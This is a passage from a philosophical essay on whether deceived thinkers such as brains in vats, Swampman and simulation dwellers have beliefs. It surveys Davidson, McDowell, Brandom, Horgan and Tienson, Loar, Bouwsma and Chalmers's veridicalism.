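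Davidson thought a reasoner could use this argument on themselves. Anyone who wonders whether their beliefs are true must know what a belief is, and can work out from this that beliefs are mostly true. He claimed only that there is a presumption in favour of each belief, which grows stronger the better the belief fits with the rest, and did not infer that all true beliefs are knowledge. Byrne (1996), in *Spin Control*, asks whether this justifies any individual belief or only the whole system. Someone who is told that most of her beliefs are true cannot tell from that alone whether her belief about the fire is true.

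### An interpreter who knows everything

The linguist finds the man right only by her own standards. If they both think that whales are fish, they will understand each other and both be wrong. Davidson granted that people share such errors, but denied that most of their beliefs could be wrong in this way. He imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would cause the man to accept any given sentence. Using the linguist's method, this interpreter would find the man mostly right. Since the interpreter's standards are correct, the man really would be mostly right. The interpreter could then apply the same method to the linguist and find her mostly right too.

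Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in "Davidson's Theism" that the argument works only if such an interpreter exists. If there isn't one, the argument is about my beliefs in an imaginary world that contains one, and they might be less accurate in the actual world. Anthony Brueckner answered that the interpreter only has to be possible. He could belong to a different possible world, provided that he knew everything about this one and applied his method to me as I actually am.

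Brueckner's repair answers that objection, but there is a simpler one. An interpreter who knew everything would already know what I believe and need no method for finding out. Davidson has to assume that matching beliefs to their normal causes would give the right answer, which a content internalist denies. An internalist would expect an all-knowing observer to see that the brain in the vat falsely believes there is a fire.

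So the story of the all-knowing interpreter can reassure only people who already accept Davidson's account of belief. Davidson came close to saying this himself when he later wrote that he had set out to describe how communication works, not to refute the sceptic, and that anyone who accepts the description can tell the sceptic "to get lost".

### Why one thinker is not enough

"Whatever normally causes it" does not pick out a single cause. When a child learns to say "table", a table reflects light, the light reaches her eyes, and signals travel along her nerves. Each of these events regularly comes before the word. The nerve signals might even seem the best candidate for what she is talking about, since she would say "table" whenever they occurred, with or without a table.

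Davidson's solution was to bring in a second person. The child's father also sees the table, and he smiles when she says the right word. He can't observe her nerve signals, but they both respond to the table, and he responds to what she says about it. Davidson compared this to triangulation, in which a surveyor locates a distant point by taking bearings from two places. The child's word is about the table because the lines from her and her father meet there.

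Davidson thought that without another creature, there would be no fact about whether a child was responding to tables or to her own nerve endings. He remarked that the solipsist's world "can be any size". He also thought that having a belief requires understanding that it might be false, and that a creature can get this idea only by communicating with another. The two don't have to speak the same language. If one of the last two people on Earth spoke only Sherpa and the other only English, they could still learn to understand each other.

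The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a transcendental argument against doubt about other minds. The argument is that I have thoughts, and I could not have them unless other thinkers shared a world with me, so other thinkers exist. If this is right, the man in the void has no beliefs, because nobody there responds to the same things as he does. Davidson accepted a similar conclusion about Robinson Crusoe, denying that a Crusoe who had *never* communicated with anyone could speak a language.

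This condition doesn't rule out Putnam's brains, because the computer links them. When one brain seems to point out a tree and another agrees, the same part of the program may be affecting both. The two brains and that part of the program then form Davidson's triangle, with the software in place of the table. These brains could apparently have conversations, and most of what they told each other would be true.

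However, it is doubtful that a second person settles what the child is talking about. The lamp that lights the table also affects both her and her father, so it is a common cause of their responses too. Davidson can say that people naturally classify tables together and don't classify lamps with the things they light up. But if natural ways of classifying settle what the child is talking about, it is unclear why her own aren't enough. A lone creature that reaches for a fruit, misses and reaches again looks as though it is after the fruit. Davidson would reply that it looks that way to *us* because we see the fruit too.

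### Swampman

In his best-known example, Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, which he calls Swampman. Swampman has met no one when it leaves the swamp, but it seems to recognise Davidson's friends and greets them in English. It moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices any difference.

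Davidson holds that Swampman can't recognise the friends or remember the house, because it has never come across them before. This is easy to accept. He also makes the stronger claim that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes. It didn't learn the sound "house", for example, in circumstances that would give it a meaning.

Swampman closely resembles the victim who came into existence a moment ago in an ordinary kitchen. This victim may say "that kettle is boiling" while a real kettle boils in front of it. On Davidson's view, the victim has no beliefs yet, so it is not deceived about its childhood.

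Davidson did not rule out thought in accidental or artificial creatures. Swampman needs time to build up a history of dealing with things like houses and friends, but Davidson doesn't say how much. Suppose Swampman steps back onto the pavement as a bus approaches, once on its first day and again at some later date. On Davidson's view, it believes that a bus is coming only on the later date, though its brain may respond in the same way both times. Swampman is also an odd example for Davidson to rely on, since he elsewhere expressed a general distrust of thought experiments about conditions that never arise.

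Davidson's view of Swampman is hard to reconcile with his account of interpretation. If the linguist followed Swampman home, she would find that houses make it accept "that's a house" and buses make it accept "that's a bus". By her usual method, she would credit it with mostly true beliefs that same day. Yet Davidson says it has no beliefs, while the lifelong brain in a vat, which has never been near a house, apparently has many true beliefs about its computer.

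Davidson's view could be made consistent by requiring the interpreter to be fully informed. She would then know about the lightning, and could take the normal cause of a response to be whatever has caused similar responses in the past. The computer caused the brain's past responses, whereas Swampman has no past. But then an interpreter can't tell what someone believes just by discovering which sentences they would accept and when.

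Davidson's requirement of a second thinker causes further trouble, because a brain alone in its vat has nobody to triangulate with. He approves of an argument by the American philosopher Tyler Burge that a brain in a vat could not be radically deceived for long, but says in the same essay that nobody is justified in attributing thoughts to a creature that doesn't communicate. He can't consistently hold that the lone brain has true beliefs about its computer and that having beliefs requires a second thinker. If he keeps both principles, only vat brains that are linked to each other have true beliefs.

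### Illusion as a failure to perceive

McDowell thinks of illusion as a failure to do something we can do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line looks longer than the other. Someone who is taken in has failed to see how long the lines are, and this counts as a failure because people can often see how long things are. Similarly, an archer who shoots wide has failed at something she can do, while a branch that falls beside the target hasn't failed at anything.

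On McDowell's account, a being can have beliefs about its surroundings only if it can take in facts about them and act on those facts. It will often make mistakes, but these are failures of an ability that sometimes succeeds. The man in the void and the lifelong brain in a vat lack this ability, because they have never perceived anything and have no prospect of doing so. They therefore can't suffer illusions. A recent victim has the ability but is in a place where it fails.

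This goes with a view about perception called disjunctivism. Brandom (2000), in *No Experience Necessary*, explains that for McDowell, seeing a fire and hallucinating one have nothing in common except that the person can't tell them apart. When a woman sees a fire, her experience presents her with the fact that there is a fire, but when she hallucinates one, there is no such fact to present. McDowell is rejecting philosophers' traditional assumption that she has the same experience in both cases and that the only difference is whether the fire is there. The name "disjunctivism" comes from the "either … or" in the description of her situation: either she sees a fire or she merely seems to.

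McDowell's main reason is about content rather than knowledge. He thinks that if all anyone ever had were experiences that could be just the same without any fire, it would be a mystery how they could even *seem* to be of a fire. Conant calls this problem Kantian. In *Resolute Disjunctivism* (2025), Conant reports McDowell's suggestion that disjunctivism expresses the core of Kant's criticism of Descartes, but argues that McDowell's version does not fully achieve this and needs reworking.

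It isn't obvious that having an ability requires ever having used it successfully. A parachute that stays in its bag for twenty years is still able to open. A sceptic could say that the lifelong brain in a vat is also able to see, and would do so if somebody gave it eyes. McDowell's defender can answer that the parachute works as it is, whereas the brain would need a new body. A heap of silk and cord can't open just because someone could make a parachute out of it. But a brain that matches a sighted person's neuron for neuron is more like a packed parachute than a heap of silk. The defender needs a reason for saying that the missing eyes and body are part of the ability, not just equipment for using it.

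### McDowell's transcendental argument

McDowell later presented disjunctivism as the conclusion of a transcendental argument. McDowell (2005), in *A concepção disjuntiva da experiência como material para um argumento transcendental*, compares it with the arguments Strawson had hoped to use against the sceptic. The paper appeared in English in 2006 and again in a 2008 collection. The argument goes roughly as follows:

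1. Experience at least purports to reveal how things are in our surroundings.
2. We can make sense of this only if we can make sense of experience that really does reveal how things are.
3. We could not make sense of such experience if seeing and merely seeming to see were at bottom the same.
4. So they are not at bottom the same.

A sceptic who says that experience may mislead us has to accept that it purports to reveal the environment. McDowell (2006), in *Response to Stelios Virvidakis*, describes this as a common starting point for transcendental arguments. His conclusion is only about what perceiving is, so it avoids Stroud's objection. If he is right, the sceptic can't argue that because a hallucination falls short of a fact, even the best experience must too.

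The argument doesn't rule out the genius's victim. Its second line requires only that the *idea* of successful perception make sense, and it can make sense even if no one has ever perceived anything. To show that the victim suffers no illusions, McDowell needs the stronger claim that a being must itself be able to perceive, and the four lines don't establish this.

Crispin Wright argues in *Comment on John McDowell's "The disjunctive conception of experience"* that disjunctivism doesn't remove the doubt either. He thinks sceptical doubt comes from the fact that seeing and hallucinating appear the same, not from the assumption that they share a common core. A real pearl and a glass imitation may have nothing in common except their looks. If a buyer can't tell them apart, learning that pearls are a completely different kind of thing from glass won't help her decide which one she is holding.

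McDowell can reply that she may know a real pearl when she sees one, even though an imitation would have fooled her. Neither this nor Williamson's similar reply about evidence helps a reasoner find out whether they have any knowledge. Snowdon (2014), in *McDowell on Skepticism, Disjunctivism, and Transcendental Arguments*, finds it unclear whether the transcendental argument strengthens McDowell's response to scepticism.

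This might not trouble McDowell much, because he was mainly interested in a different worry. In *Experiencing the World*, he says that people who are anxious about how thought connects to reality often mistake the problem for one about knowledge. He thinks their real difficulty is understanding how thoughts can be about the world at all. In *McDowell's Conceptualist Therapy for Skepticism*, Echeverri (2009) says that McDowell traces both worries to a feeling of distance between mind and world, and hopes to cure them together. Echeverri thinks the cure fails, because someone can be satisfied that their beliefs are about the world and still ask what justifies them.

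The case for disjunctivism doesn't depend entirely on this argument. Gersel (2024), in *McDowell's overlooked argument for disjunctivism*, starts from consciousness and knowledge instead. The rough idea is that some of what distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief must be accessible to consciousness, so we can use assumptions about consciousness to learn how far our knowledge extends.

### McDowell on brains in vats

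In a 1994 article on perception, which Byrne quotes, McDowell says that a brain's activity, even if it matches that of someone who is thinking, is "by itself no ground at all" for attributing a mind to the brain. Because he says "by itself", he doesn't rule out attributing thoughts to a brain that once belonged to a living person. That attribution could rest on the person's earlier life as well as the brain's present activity.

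In the same article McDowell discusses a frog, which perceives because it copes with its surroundings by catching insects and getting away from predators. The frog's brain helps it do this, but the frog is what lives in the pond. A computer might supply a brain in a vat with signals just like those from a frog's eyes and tongue, but the brain would not live in a pond, catch anything or escape from anything.

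In *Mind and World*, published the same year, McDowell complains that Davidson's answer to the vat "works the wrong way round". A reasoner seems to see a dog in a manger and worries that there may be no dog. Davidson reassures them that even in a vat their belief would probably be true, though it would be about the computer. The reasoner wanted assurance that there is a dog, but McDowell says this answer only gives us a dizzying sense that our grip on our own beliefs is "not as firm as we thought".

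McDowell concedes that Davidson can explain how people know what they believe. But he objects that Davidson's interpreter can replace the dog with a state of the computer while everything strikes the believer just as before. Byrne interprets this as the worry that if the same experience could have been of a computer state, the dog seems to be hidden behind the experience.

Byrne thinks Davidson could escape by denying that the brain has the same experience as the reasoner. Some philosophers hold that what an experience is like depends only on what it represents. Davidson doesn't treat experience as representing anything, so Byrne offers him a version on which what an experience is like depends on what the person believes. The brain's beliefs are about the computer and the reasoner's are about a dog, so Davidson could say the two experiences feel quite different. Byrne notes that the theory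 allows this answer but doesn't require it.

Davidson could also say that no one could interpret the brain, any more than "a pickled walnut". If a being without mental content has no experience, the brain would not experience anything. Byrne thinks this fits well with much of what Davidson wrote. McDowell can't easily object, given what he says about the activity of a brain.

Others have defended Davidson without changing his view. *Critical Notice* (Pietroski 1996) argues that truth already relates thoughts to the world, so someone who accepts that most of their beliefs are true has no reason to fear that their thinking is out of touch with the world. *Conceptual schemes and empiricism* (Coll Mármol 2007) says that McDowell misunderstands Davidson, who was rejecting a whole way of thinking about meaning and knowledge, not just one theory of experience.

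Pietroski is right that someone with true beliefs about a computer is in touch with something, but that would hardly satisfy a person who had spent years believing they were looking after a dog. McDowell's complaint is strongest against the reading of Davidson on which the brain has true beliefs, and largely disappears if the brain has no beliefs.

### Brandom: beliefs as commitments

Brandom agrees with McDowell that only a being with concepts can have beliefs, but doesn't think experience is needed to explain them. He remarks that his 750-page book *Making It Explicit* mentions the word "experience" but never uses it.

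In *No Experience Necessary*, Brandom asks what it takes to report that something is red. The speaker must be able to respond reliably to red things, but so can a pigeon or a photocell. A trainer could teach a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it saw something red. In his view, the parrot would not be *claiming* anything, because it doesn't know what would follow from the claim (that the thing is coloured), what would support it (that the thing is scarlet), or what would count against it (that the thing is green).

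According to Brandom, a person who makes a claim undertakes a commitment. Others may ask what entitles her to it, and she may have to withdraw it if she can't answer. Brandom calls this giving and asking for reasons, a phrase he takes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. On this view, a belief is a commitment of this kind, and what it is about depends on its connections with other commitments.

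Workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can learn to do it reliably without knowing what they are responding to. They may think they go by sight when they actually go by smell. If a worker knows she is reliable, Brandom counts her correct judgement that a chick is male as observational knowledge, even though the chick doesn't look male to her. McDowell distinguishes cases like this from genuine perception, in which the fact itself becomes visible.

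On Brandom's account, the vivid experiences that the evil genius gives his victim would not be enough for beliefs. The victim, alone in the void, has never been accountable to anyone, so if his lips form the words "What a lovely fire", he is in much the same position as the parrot. This applies Brandom's account to the sceptic's story, but his own targets in the paper are theories of perception, and he says that his points about observation don't depend on this particular explanation of what the parrot lacks.

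A genius who talked with his victim would be harder to exclude. Suppose he invents a friend for a lifelong victim and speaks as that friend. When the victim says that there is a fire, the friend asks how he knows, points out that there is no smoke and remembers his answer the next day. The friend is imaginary, but the genius really is asking for reasons and keeping track of the replies. Brandom seems to have little reason to deny that this victim has commitments, unless he also requires the victim to have dealt with real fires.

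Davidson, McDowell and Brandom did not discuss every deceived thinker that sceptics imagine, so the table shows what their conditions for having beliefs seem to imply about each one.

| Victim | Davidson | McDowell | Brandom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man created a moment ago in a void | No beliefs: no history and no companion | No beliefs: nothing he can perceive | No beliefs: nobody to answer to |
| Lone lifelong brain in a vat | True beliefs about the computer, or none if it needs a companion | No ground for finding a mind | No beliefs, unless someone exchanges reasons with it |
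| Putnam's linked brains | Mostly true beliefs about the program | Probably none about their surroundings | Beliefs, if they can hold one another to account |
| Recent victim | Ordinary beliefs, some now false | Ordinary beliefs, some now false | Ordinary beliefs, some now false |
| Being created a moment ago in a kitchen | No beliefs yet | Working eyes, but perhaps no concept of a kettle | No beliefs yet |

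On Brandom's account, solitude need not end the recent victim's beliefs, even though nobody can question him now. He is like a sailor alone at sea who keeps her opinions when her radio breaks, because other people taught her to defend them and she can still question herself.

### Infants, animals and people who grow up alone

Babies and dogs are more awkward cases for these conditions than any deceived reasoner. A baby watches her mother hide a toy under a cushion and then lifts the cushion. A dog hears its owner's car and runs to the door. Neither can give a reason or withdraw a claim, yet we naturally say that the baby believes the toy is there and that the dog believes its owner is home.

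Davidson accepted that a dog responds to a bell, but not that it thinks about one. He said there was no need to be dogmatic about where thought begins, but suggested that it requires a language with something like our words "some" and "all". By that standard, a toddler who says "doggie" is still on the way to having thoughts.

Brandom distinguishes *sentience*, the awareness people share with other mammals, from *sapience*, which requires concepts. According to Brandom, McDowell also denies that cats and chimpanzees have perceptual experience in the demanding sense, since McDowell thinks people acquire it only when they learn a language. This is a little hard to reconcile with what McDowell says about the frog, unless he means that the frog perceives in some less demanding way.

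Suppose a girl has grown up alone on an island since before she could talk. She sets traps for crabs, moves them when they stay empty and stores food before the rainy season. Brandom's condition seems to deny her beliefs, and so does Davidson's requirement that a thinker communicate. Davidson claimed that such a thinker is impossible, not just that human children need looking after, so it wouldn't be enough for him to reply that nobody has shown a child could develop this way without company. If she did reason about crabs, both conditions would be wrong. McDowell's appeal to the ability to cope with an environment fits her better, though his view about language counts against her having beliefs.

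Defenders can reply that babies, dogs and the girl on the island have something simpler than belief. This makes the strict conditions more plausible, but it also helps the sceptic, because creatures with only this simpler state can still be fooled. A trout that snaps at an angler's artificial fly has made some kind of mistake, even though it could not defend a claim about flies. If the genius could mislead his victim in the same way, it would not matter much that the victim had no beliefs in Brandom's sense.

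McDowell's frog example suggests an answer. The angler can fool the trout because the trout usually gets a real fly when it snaps at small things on the water. A lifelong brain in a vat has never got anything by responding to its surroundings, so the computer has no success to imitate. But the first thing a young trout snaps at may be an artificial fly, and the trout still seems to be fooled. The defender could say that the trout inherited its way of feeding from ancestors that caught real flies. A brain that scientists removed from a human baby at birth would also have inherited ways of responding from ancestors who coped with the world, but Putnam's brains would not, because they came about by chance and have no ancestors.

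## Whether the victim has false beliefs, true beliefs or none

Suppose the genius keeps the man in the void alive for forty years and feeds his brain the experiences of an ordinary life. One evening he thinks "there is a fire in front of me". His double on Earth, whose brain has been in exactly the same states all along, thinks the same words in front of a real fire, and the double's belief is true. Philosophers disagree about whether the man in the void has a false belief, a true one or none. The success of the sceptic's two-step argument depends on the answer.

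| Verdict on the man's thought | "He is deluded and ignorant" | "I may be no better placed" |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Stands | I need some other answer, for example that he and I have different evidence |
| True belief | Fails for the fire, though he may be wrong about his past or his friends | I can know that there is a fire without ruling out the genius, but perhaps not what the fire ultimately is |
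| No belief | Fails, because he is no more deluded than a stone | There is no deluded thinker for me to compare myself with |

### Whether experience has content of its own

In 2002 the American philosophers Horgan and Tienson gave an argument on which the man in the void has false beliefs. George Graham later joined them in defending this view of experience. In outline, the argument is:

1. Much of what people think and perceive has content that depends only on what it is like for them to think or perceive it.
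2. What it is like depends only on what is going on in their brains.
3. So beings whose brains match share this content, whatever their surroundings.

To support the first line, Horgan and Tienson describe seeing a picture that hangs crooked. Any being whose experience has always been just like yours, perhaps a brain in a vat, would have the same visual experience. That experience, like yours, is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of it. The being might seem to fetch a level and find that the wall is uneven, or seem to discover that the picture is a hologram. It accepts what it seems to see, and this acceptance feels like believing and seems to guide what it does. Horgan and Tienson conclude that it really believes there is a crooked picture, and they say the same about its thought that there is beer in the fridge.

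The second line of argument rests on how the senses work. A fire affects experience only through the eyes and skin, which affect it only by sending signals to the brain. According to this argument, a brain without a body would have the same experience if a computer sent it the same signals.

Horgan and Tienson accept part of Putnam's view. When two men look at different barns and each says "that's an old barn", a different barn makes each statement true. But each statement is true only if the speaker is facing a real barn, not a stage set, and the barn is old. Which barn matters depends on where the speaker is, but Horgan and Tienson think this shared condition depends only on what his experience is like.

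The man in the void is wrong by that condition, because there is no fire in front of him. That gives the sceptic the victim the argument requires, someone who believes he is sitting by a fire and has no idea where he is.

An externalist will reply that the argument assumes the sceptical scenario leaves the content of our beliefs unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* points out that the scenario has to do this if it is to make those beliefs false. Externalism implies that content can change even when the stimulation of the senses stays the same, though people readily infer that it doesn't. The example of the level doesn't settle the matter, because it shows only that the brain in the vat would go through the same series of experiences as you. The dispute is over whether those experiences are about pictures and walls.

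Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, find too little reason to think that what an experience is like determines what the person having it believes. They are even more doubtful about thoughts that go beyond perception, such as the one about the beer.

Other externalists deny that experience depends only on the brain. Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, describes theories that identify colours, sounds and smells with physical properties of things in the environment. On these theories, a person is conscious of the orange of a fire only if their senses are suitably connected to that property, and the man in the void has no such connection. Horgan and Tienson think it is self-evident on reflection that experience is internal, but that won't persuade someone who has reflected and disagrees.

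Their point about nerves doesn't settle the matter either. A mint affects a coin only by shaping its metal, yet a forger's exact copy is not a genuine coin. Someone could similarly accept that the world affects experience only through the brain, but deny that a matching brain must have the same experience. But this is much harder to believe about the warmth of a fire than about a coin, and I suspect most of the internalist's support comes from that difference.

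### A thought that aims at nothing

An internalist doesn't have to say the man's belief is false. Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, agrees with externalists that a thinker's relations to the world determine what a thought refers to and what would make it true. But he thinks there is more to content than reference and truth conditions.

Suppose someone shows you a series of lemons that look exactly alike, and you think "that's yellow" about each. You later learn that some were hallucinations. All your thoughts pointed at something in the same visual way, even when nothing was there. Loar calls this feature directedness and says that people can identify it in their own experience.

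Externalists can accept that a thought about a missing lemon is directed at something without referring to anything. They will say that the thought still has content because you have seen yellow things and solid objects before, so your general ideas of them refer to something. Loar therefore has to show that general ideas can also be directed without referring. His example is someone who can recognise a kind of elm by its bark and branches but doesn't know its name. In a world where a different kind of tree looked just like that, the person could have had the same idea, and it would have referred to the other kind. Loar thinks this holds even for basic ideas of shape and distance. If so, an isolated brain that matched yours would share the directedness of all your thoughts about the world but none of their references. He acknowledges that "All externalists abandon me at this point".

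On Loar's view, the man in the void thinks of a fire exactly as his double does, but his thought probably refers to nothing. It is less clear whether his belief is false, because Loar holds that the man's surroundings determine what would make it true. This does little harm to the sceptic's case, since the man still seems to himself to be looking at a fire and knows nothing about where he is, which is already more than the transcendental reply allows.

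McDowell had complained that a mind whose contents were all internal would have no view of a world at all and would be "all darkness within". Loar thinks this description fits externalism better, because externalists hold that whatever is in a person's head is blank unless something outside supplies content. He admits that imagining what it is like to be an isolated brain doesn't prove that its thoughts have content, but he only wants to show that the idea makes sense. If he succeeds, he refutes the claim that the story of the deceived victim contradicts itself.

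### Tom's flowers

In a 1949 story by the American philosopher O. K. Bouwsma, the evil genius tries to deceive a young man called Tom. The genius first turns everything into paper, but Tom soon notices because paper flowers don't feel or smell like flowers. The genius then destroys everything and gives Tom experiences that always match his expectations, so the flowers Tom sees also smell right and bend when he picks them.

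The genius wants Tom to know how clever the trick is, but cannot get him to see it. Tom knows what an illusion is, such as the flowers in a mirror, which he can see but can't pick or smell. The genius calls those a thin illusion and the flowers in front of the mirror a thick one. Tom replies, in effect, that a thick illusion of flowers is what he has always called flowers. Only the genius has a sense that can detect what is missing, so only he could be disappointed.

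Bouwsma assumes that calling something an illusion makes sense only if there is some way to detect it. This is close to verificationism. Since the genius did destroy the flowers, a sceptic who rejects verificationism will say that Tom is deceived so thoroughly that he has lost the means of noticing.

### Fires that consist of bits

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), the Australian philosopher David Chalmers reaches a conclusion like Tom's without assuming that undetectable differences don't matter. He wrote the paper for the website of *The Matrix* (1999), a film in which machines keep people in pods and connect their brains to a simulated city. He thinks people who had *always* lived like this would have mostly true beliefs.

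He starts with three speculations about the ordinary world:

- Beings outside physical space and time created it.
- Computation underlies its particles, much as particles underlie molecules.
- Our minds are outside physical space and interact with it.

Many religious people believe that a being outside space and time created the physical world. A few physicists and computer scientists have taken seriously the idea that physical processes are computational at bottom, and Descartes held something like the view that the mind is outside physical space but interacts with it. None of these ideas implies that there are no fires. If physicists found that particles consist of bits, they would have learned what fires are made of. Chalmers combines the three ideas and adds that the creators designed the computation as a simulation of a world. He argues that this combination describes exactly the situation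 of someone who has spent their whole life connected to a simulation. So if there are fires under the combined hypothesis, there are also fires in that person's world.

Chalmers claims that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics *could* turn out to underlie real physics, whatever hardware runs it and whether or not anybody meant it as a simulation. It also has to be connected to people's experiences in the right way, so a simulation that nobody is plugged into remains a mere simulation. This addresses the natural objection that a simulated fire isn't a fire, because Chalmers doesn't claim that simulations are real in general.

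Chalmers argues that a brain in a dark laboratory can be right when it thinks it is out in the sun. He compares it to Descartes' immaterial mind. An angel who inspected that mind would find no sunlight falling on it, but would be wrong to conclude that Descartes is not in the sun. Similarly, the brain's word "Tucson" refers to a virtual place, so the brain can be right that it is in Tucson although its vat is in New York. On this view, the hero of *The Matrix* is also right when he thinks he has hair, although he is bald in his pod.

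Putnam's similar suggestion about a lifelong brain in a vat relied on the causal connections between words and things. Chalmers considers that argument inconclusive. Eighteenth-century chemists had plenty of causal contact with burning materials, but their word "phlogiston", for a substance that these materials supposedly released, referred to nothing. Chalmers also thinks a lifelong victim can suspect the truth. Even if its word "brain" doesn't refer to brains like ours, it can correctly think, in more general words, that its experiences come from a simulation.

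### How hard the genius has to work

According to Chalmers, whether the man in the void is right about the fire depends on how the genius produces his experiences. If the genius works out a whole world in his head and derives the experiences from it, the fire exists and consists of processes in the genius's mind. If the genius works out only the room, the man is right about the fire but wrong about Paris. Chalmers finds this second case more disturbing than the first and compares it with the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives among actors on an enormous set. If the genius kept no record of the fire and made up each moment as it came, there would presumably be little for the word "fire" to refer to.

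Chalmers agrees that a recent victim is wrong about what is in front of them now but mostly right about the past. He thinks someone created a moment ago inside a new simulation is right about what is in front of them but mostly wrong about the past. He finds no external world only in the case where nothing causes the experiences and they form an orderly life by coincidence, which he considers possible but extraordinarily unlikely.

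The victim's beliefs about his friends are harder to count as true than his beliefs about fires. Chalmers doubts that "friend" can change its meaning as easily as "Tucson", so a friend has to be someone with a mind. Most of the people one meets in The Matrix do have minds, because they are real people in pods of their own. But if the genius only imagines the man's friends, the man is probably wrong to think that anyone has ever been fond of him.

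In a 2018 paper, Chalmers based his view on the idea that beliefs about the physical world are equivalent to claims about structure, according to Avnur's summary in *Veridicalism and Scepticism* (2023). Roughly, a fire is whatever plays a fire's part in a network of causes, which includes using up logs, giving off smoke and warming hands. A state of a computer or an idea in the genius's mind can play that part.

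This is the most disputable part of the view. Someone who thinks that the glow and warmth people experience belong to the fire itself will say the genius has copied the fire's pattern without making a fire. Putnam's Twin Earth also seems to count against Chalmers, since XYZ does everything that water does and isn't water. Chalmers can answer that XYZ isn't water only because *our* word developed in surroundings that contained H<sub>2</sub>O. If our surroundings had always been computational, "water" would refer to something computational. Hanley (2016) examines how words for kinds of things work in ordinary language and concludes that Chalmers's view does not defeat scepticism.

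### Whether it helps to know that there is a fire

Avnur calls Chalmers's position veridicalism, the view that the victim's beliefs about ordinary objects are mostly true and can be knowledge. He accepts it for the sake of argument, along with the consequence that I can know there are tables without knowing that I am not a victim. That consequence blocks the usual closure argument, but Avnur denies that veridicalism solves the problem.

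Before learning about veridicalism, I worry that I don't know whether there is a table here, because I might be a brain in a vat. Afterwards I know that there is a table, but I don't know whether it is an ordinary table, a state of the vat's computer or a demon's idea. Avnur thinks it would be strange to worry about the first kind of ignorance and not the second. In both cases I don't know what is causing my experience of a table, and he argues that this was always the worry.

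To show how little has changed, he invents the word "tabby" for whatever causes table experiences and behaves as tables are supposed to. A sceptic can grant that there are tabbies, since they exist even if we are brains in vats or deceived by a demon. The sceptic then knows as much about tabbies as the veridicalist knows about tables. They disagree about what to call a table, but they can rule out the same possibilities.

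He also thinks it doesn't help that veridicalism turns more of our beliefs into knowledge, because beliefs are hard to count. I believe that the table is less than ten feet away, and also that it is less than twelve feet away. But I am equally disposed to believe that the table is not a demon's idea, and that it was not made by machines running on an even number of solar panels. If veridicalism is right, my beliefs about distance are knowledge, but my beliefs about demons and machines are not.

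A veridicalist can reply that admitting we don't know what tables ultimately are is ordinary humility. People knew there was water long before they knew that it was H<sub>2</sub>O. Avnur answers that those people could later find out what water was. If I can't rule out the demon, I can never find out what a table ultimately is, because the demon could have planted any evidence I might collect. He compares this with learning that other people have minds but not whether minds are conscious, which would hardly comfort someone who had wondered whether anybody else was conscious.

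I think Avnur is right that veridicalism leaves this ignorance in place, but his sceptic concedes a lot. Someone who knows that there is a tabby knows that something outside their own mind exists and behaves in a regular way. A reasoner by the fire would know that something in front of them will burn their hand, which is much more than Descartes could claim to know at the end of the First Meditation. Avnur notes that some sceptics would not concede even that experiences have causes, which his sceptic and the veridicalist both accept.

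Gaultier (2023) suggests that if Chalmers's reasons make the victim's beliefs about ordinary things true, they also make its beliefs about the fundamental nature of things true. He adds that the victim could still be ignorant of that nature. If so, the sceptic could grant the victim true beliefs about everything, including physics, and still describe a position nobody would want to be in.

Avnur concludes that a satisfying answer has to address the claim that I don't know I am not a victim. He makes the same complaint about Dretske and Nozick. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues directly that we shouldn't take seriously the possibility that we are in a simulation, leaving aside how many of our beliefs would be true in one.

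### Alike inside, one with a mind and one without

The transcendental reply avoids Avnur's complaint, because a victim without beliefs has no table experience whose cause it could wonder about. But the reply requires accepting that only the double of the man in the void thinks about the world, even though the two match neuron for neuron. On theories that make all thought and experience depend on contact with the world, only the double has a mind. Davidson accepted a similar result for Swampman.

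Two things can be alike inside and still differ in some other respect. Of two women with matching bodies and brains, one may be a widow and the other not, because only one had a husband who died. But being a widow is a matter of having a certain past, while having a mind seems to be a matter of what is going on in a person now.

The man in the void would be rather like a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that matches a person physically but has no conscious experience. But a defender of the reply can point out that the man and his double differ physically if we count their surroundings and pasts, since the void lacks physical things such as fires and other people. The physical facts taken together may therefore still determine who has a mind, without any nonphysical ingredient.

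Suppose somebody rescues the man and shows him a real fire. He would probably say that he had been wrong for forty years, and if the false-belief verdict is correct, he is right. Chalmers would tell him to keep his old beliefs, which were mostly true of the world he lived in. A defender of the no-beliefs verdict has to tell him that he never believed anything, and that his apparent memories of those years are not memories of any thoughts. He and most people listening would find this very hard to accept. The defender can answer that Swampman would likewise insist that he had a childhood, and would be mistaken.

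The view that the victim has no beliefs is harder to accept if we consider suffering. If the genius puts the man's brain into the state of someone whose hand is in the flames, it is natural to think that the genius is doing something terrible. A defender of the view who allows sensations that are not about anything can agree. But a defender who thinks that all experience represents something has to say that nobody in the void is in pain.

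### Whether dreams count against it

Dreams seem to show that a brain can produce thoughts about fires on its own. A sleeping woman can dream that the curtains have caught fire, and wake up frightened, even though her eyes were shut and nothing around her was burning. If a few hours of isolation don't stop her from having such thoughts, it is unclear why forty years would.

If thought depends only on past contact with the world, a dreamer's waking life explains how she can think while dreaming. But this explanation doesn't work if a thinker must be coping with its surroundings *at the time*, and dreams are a good reason to reject any theory that strict. McDowell's theory seems less strict, since he allows that memory might preserve something of a mind in a brain that once had a body.

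A harder case is a man who falls into a coma at thirty and dreams until he is seventy. For the first week, his dreams are surely about the people he knew. It would be strange if they stopped being about anyone at some point, even though his brain kept working in the same way. Perhaps they never stop, in which case early contact with people is enough for someone to go on thinking about them for the rest of his life.

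None of this applies to someone who has been dreaming without waking since before birth. Chalmers thinks the fires such a dreamer sees may exist, as products of the part of the brain that generates the dream. An internalist will say they don't exist and the dreamer is deceived. A defender of the no-beliefs verdict will say there is no dream, only brain activity. Ordinary dreamers can't settle the matter, because they have all been awake.

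### People who live inside a simulation

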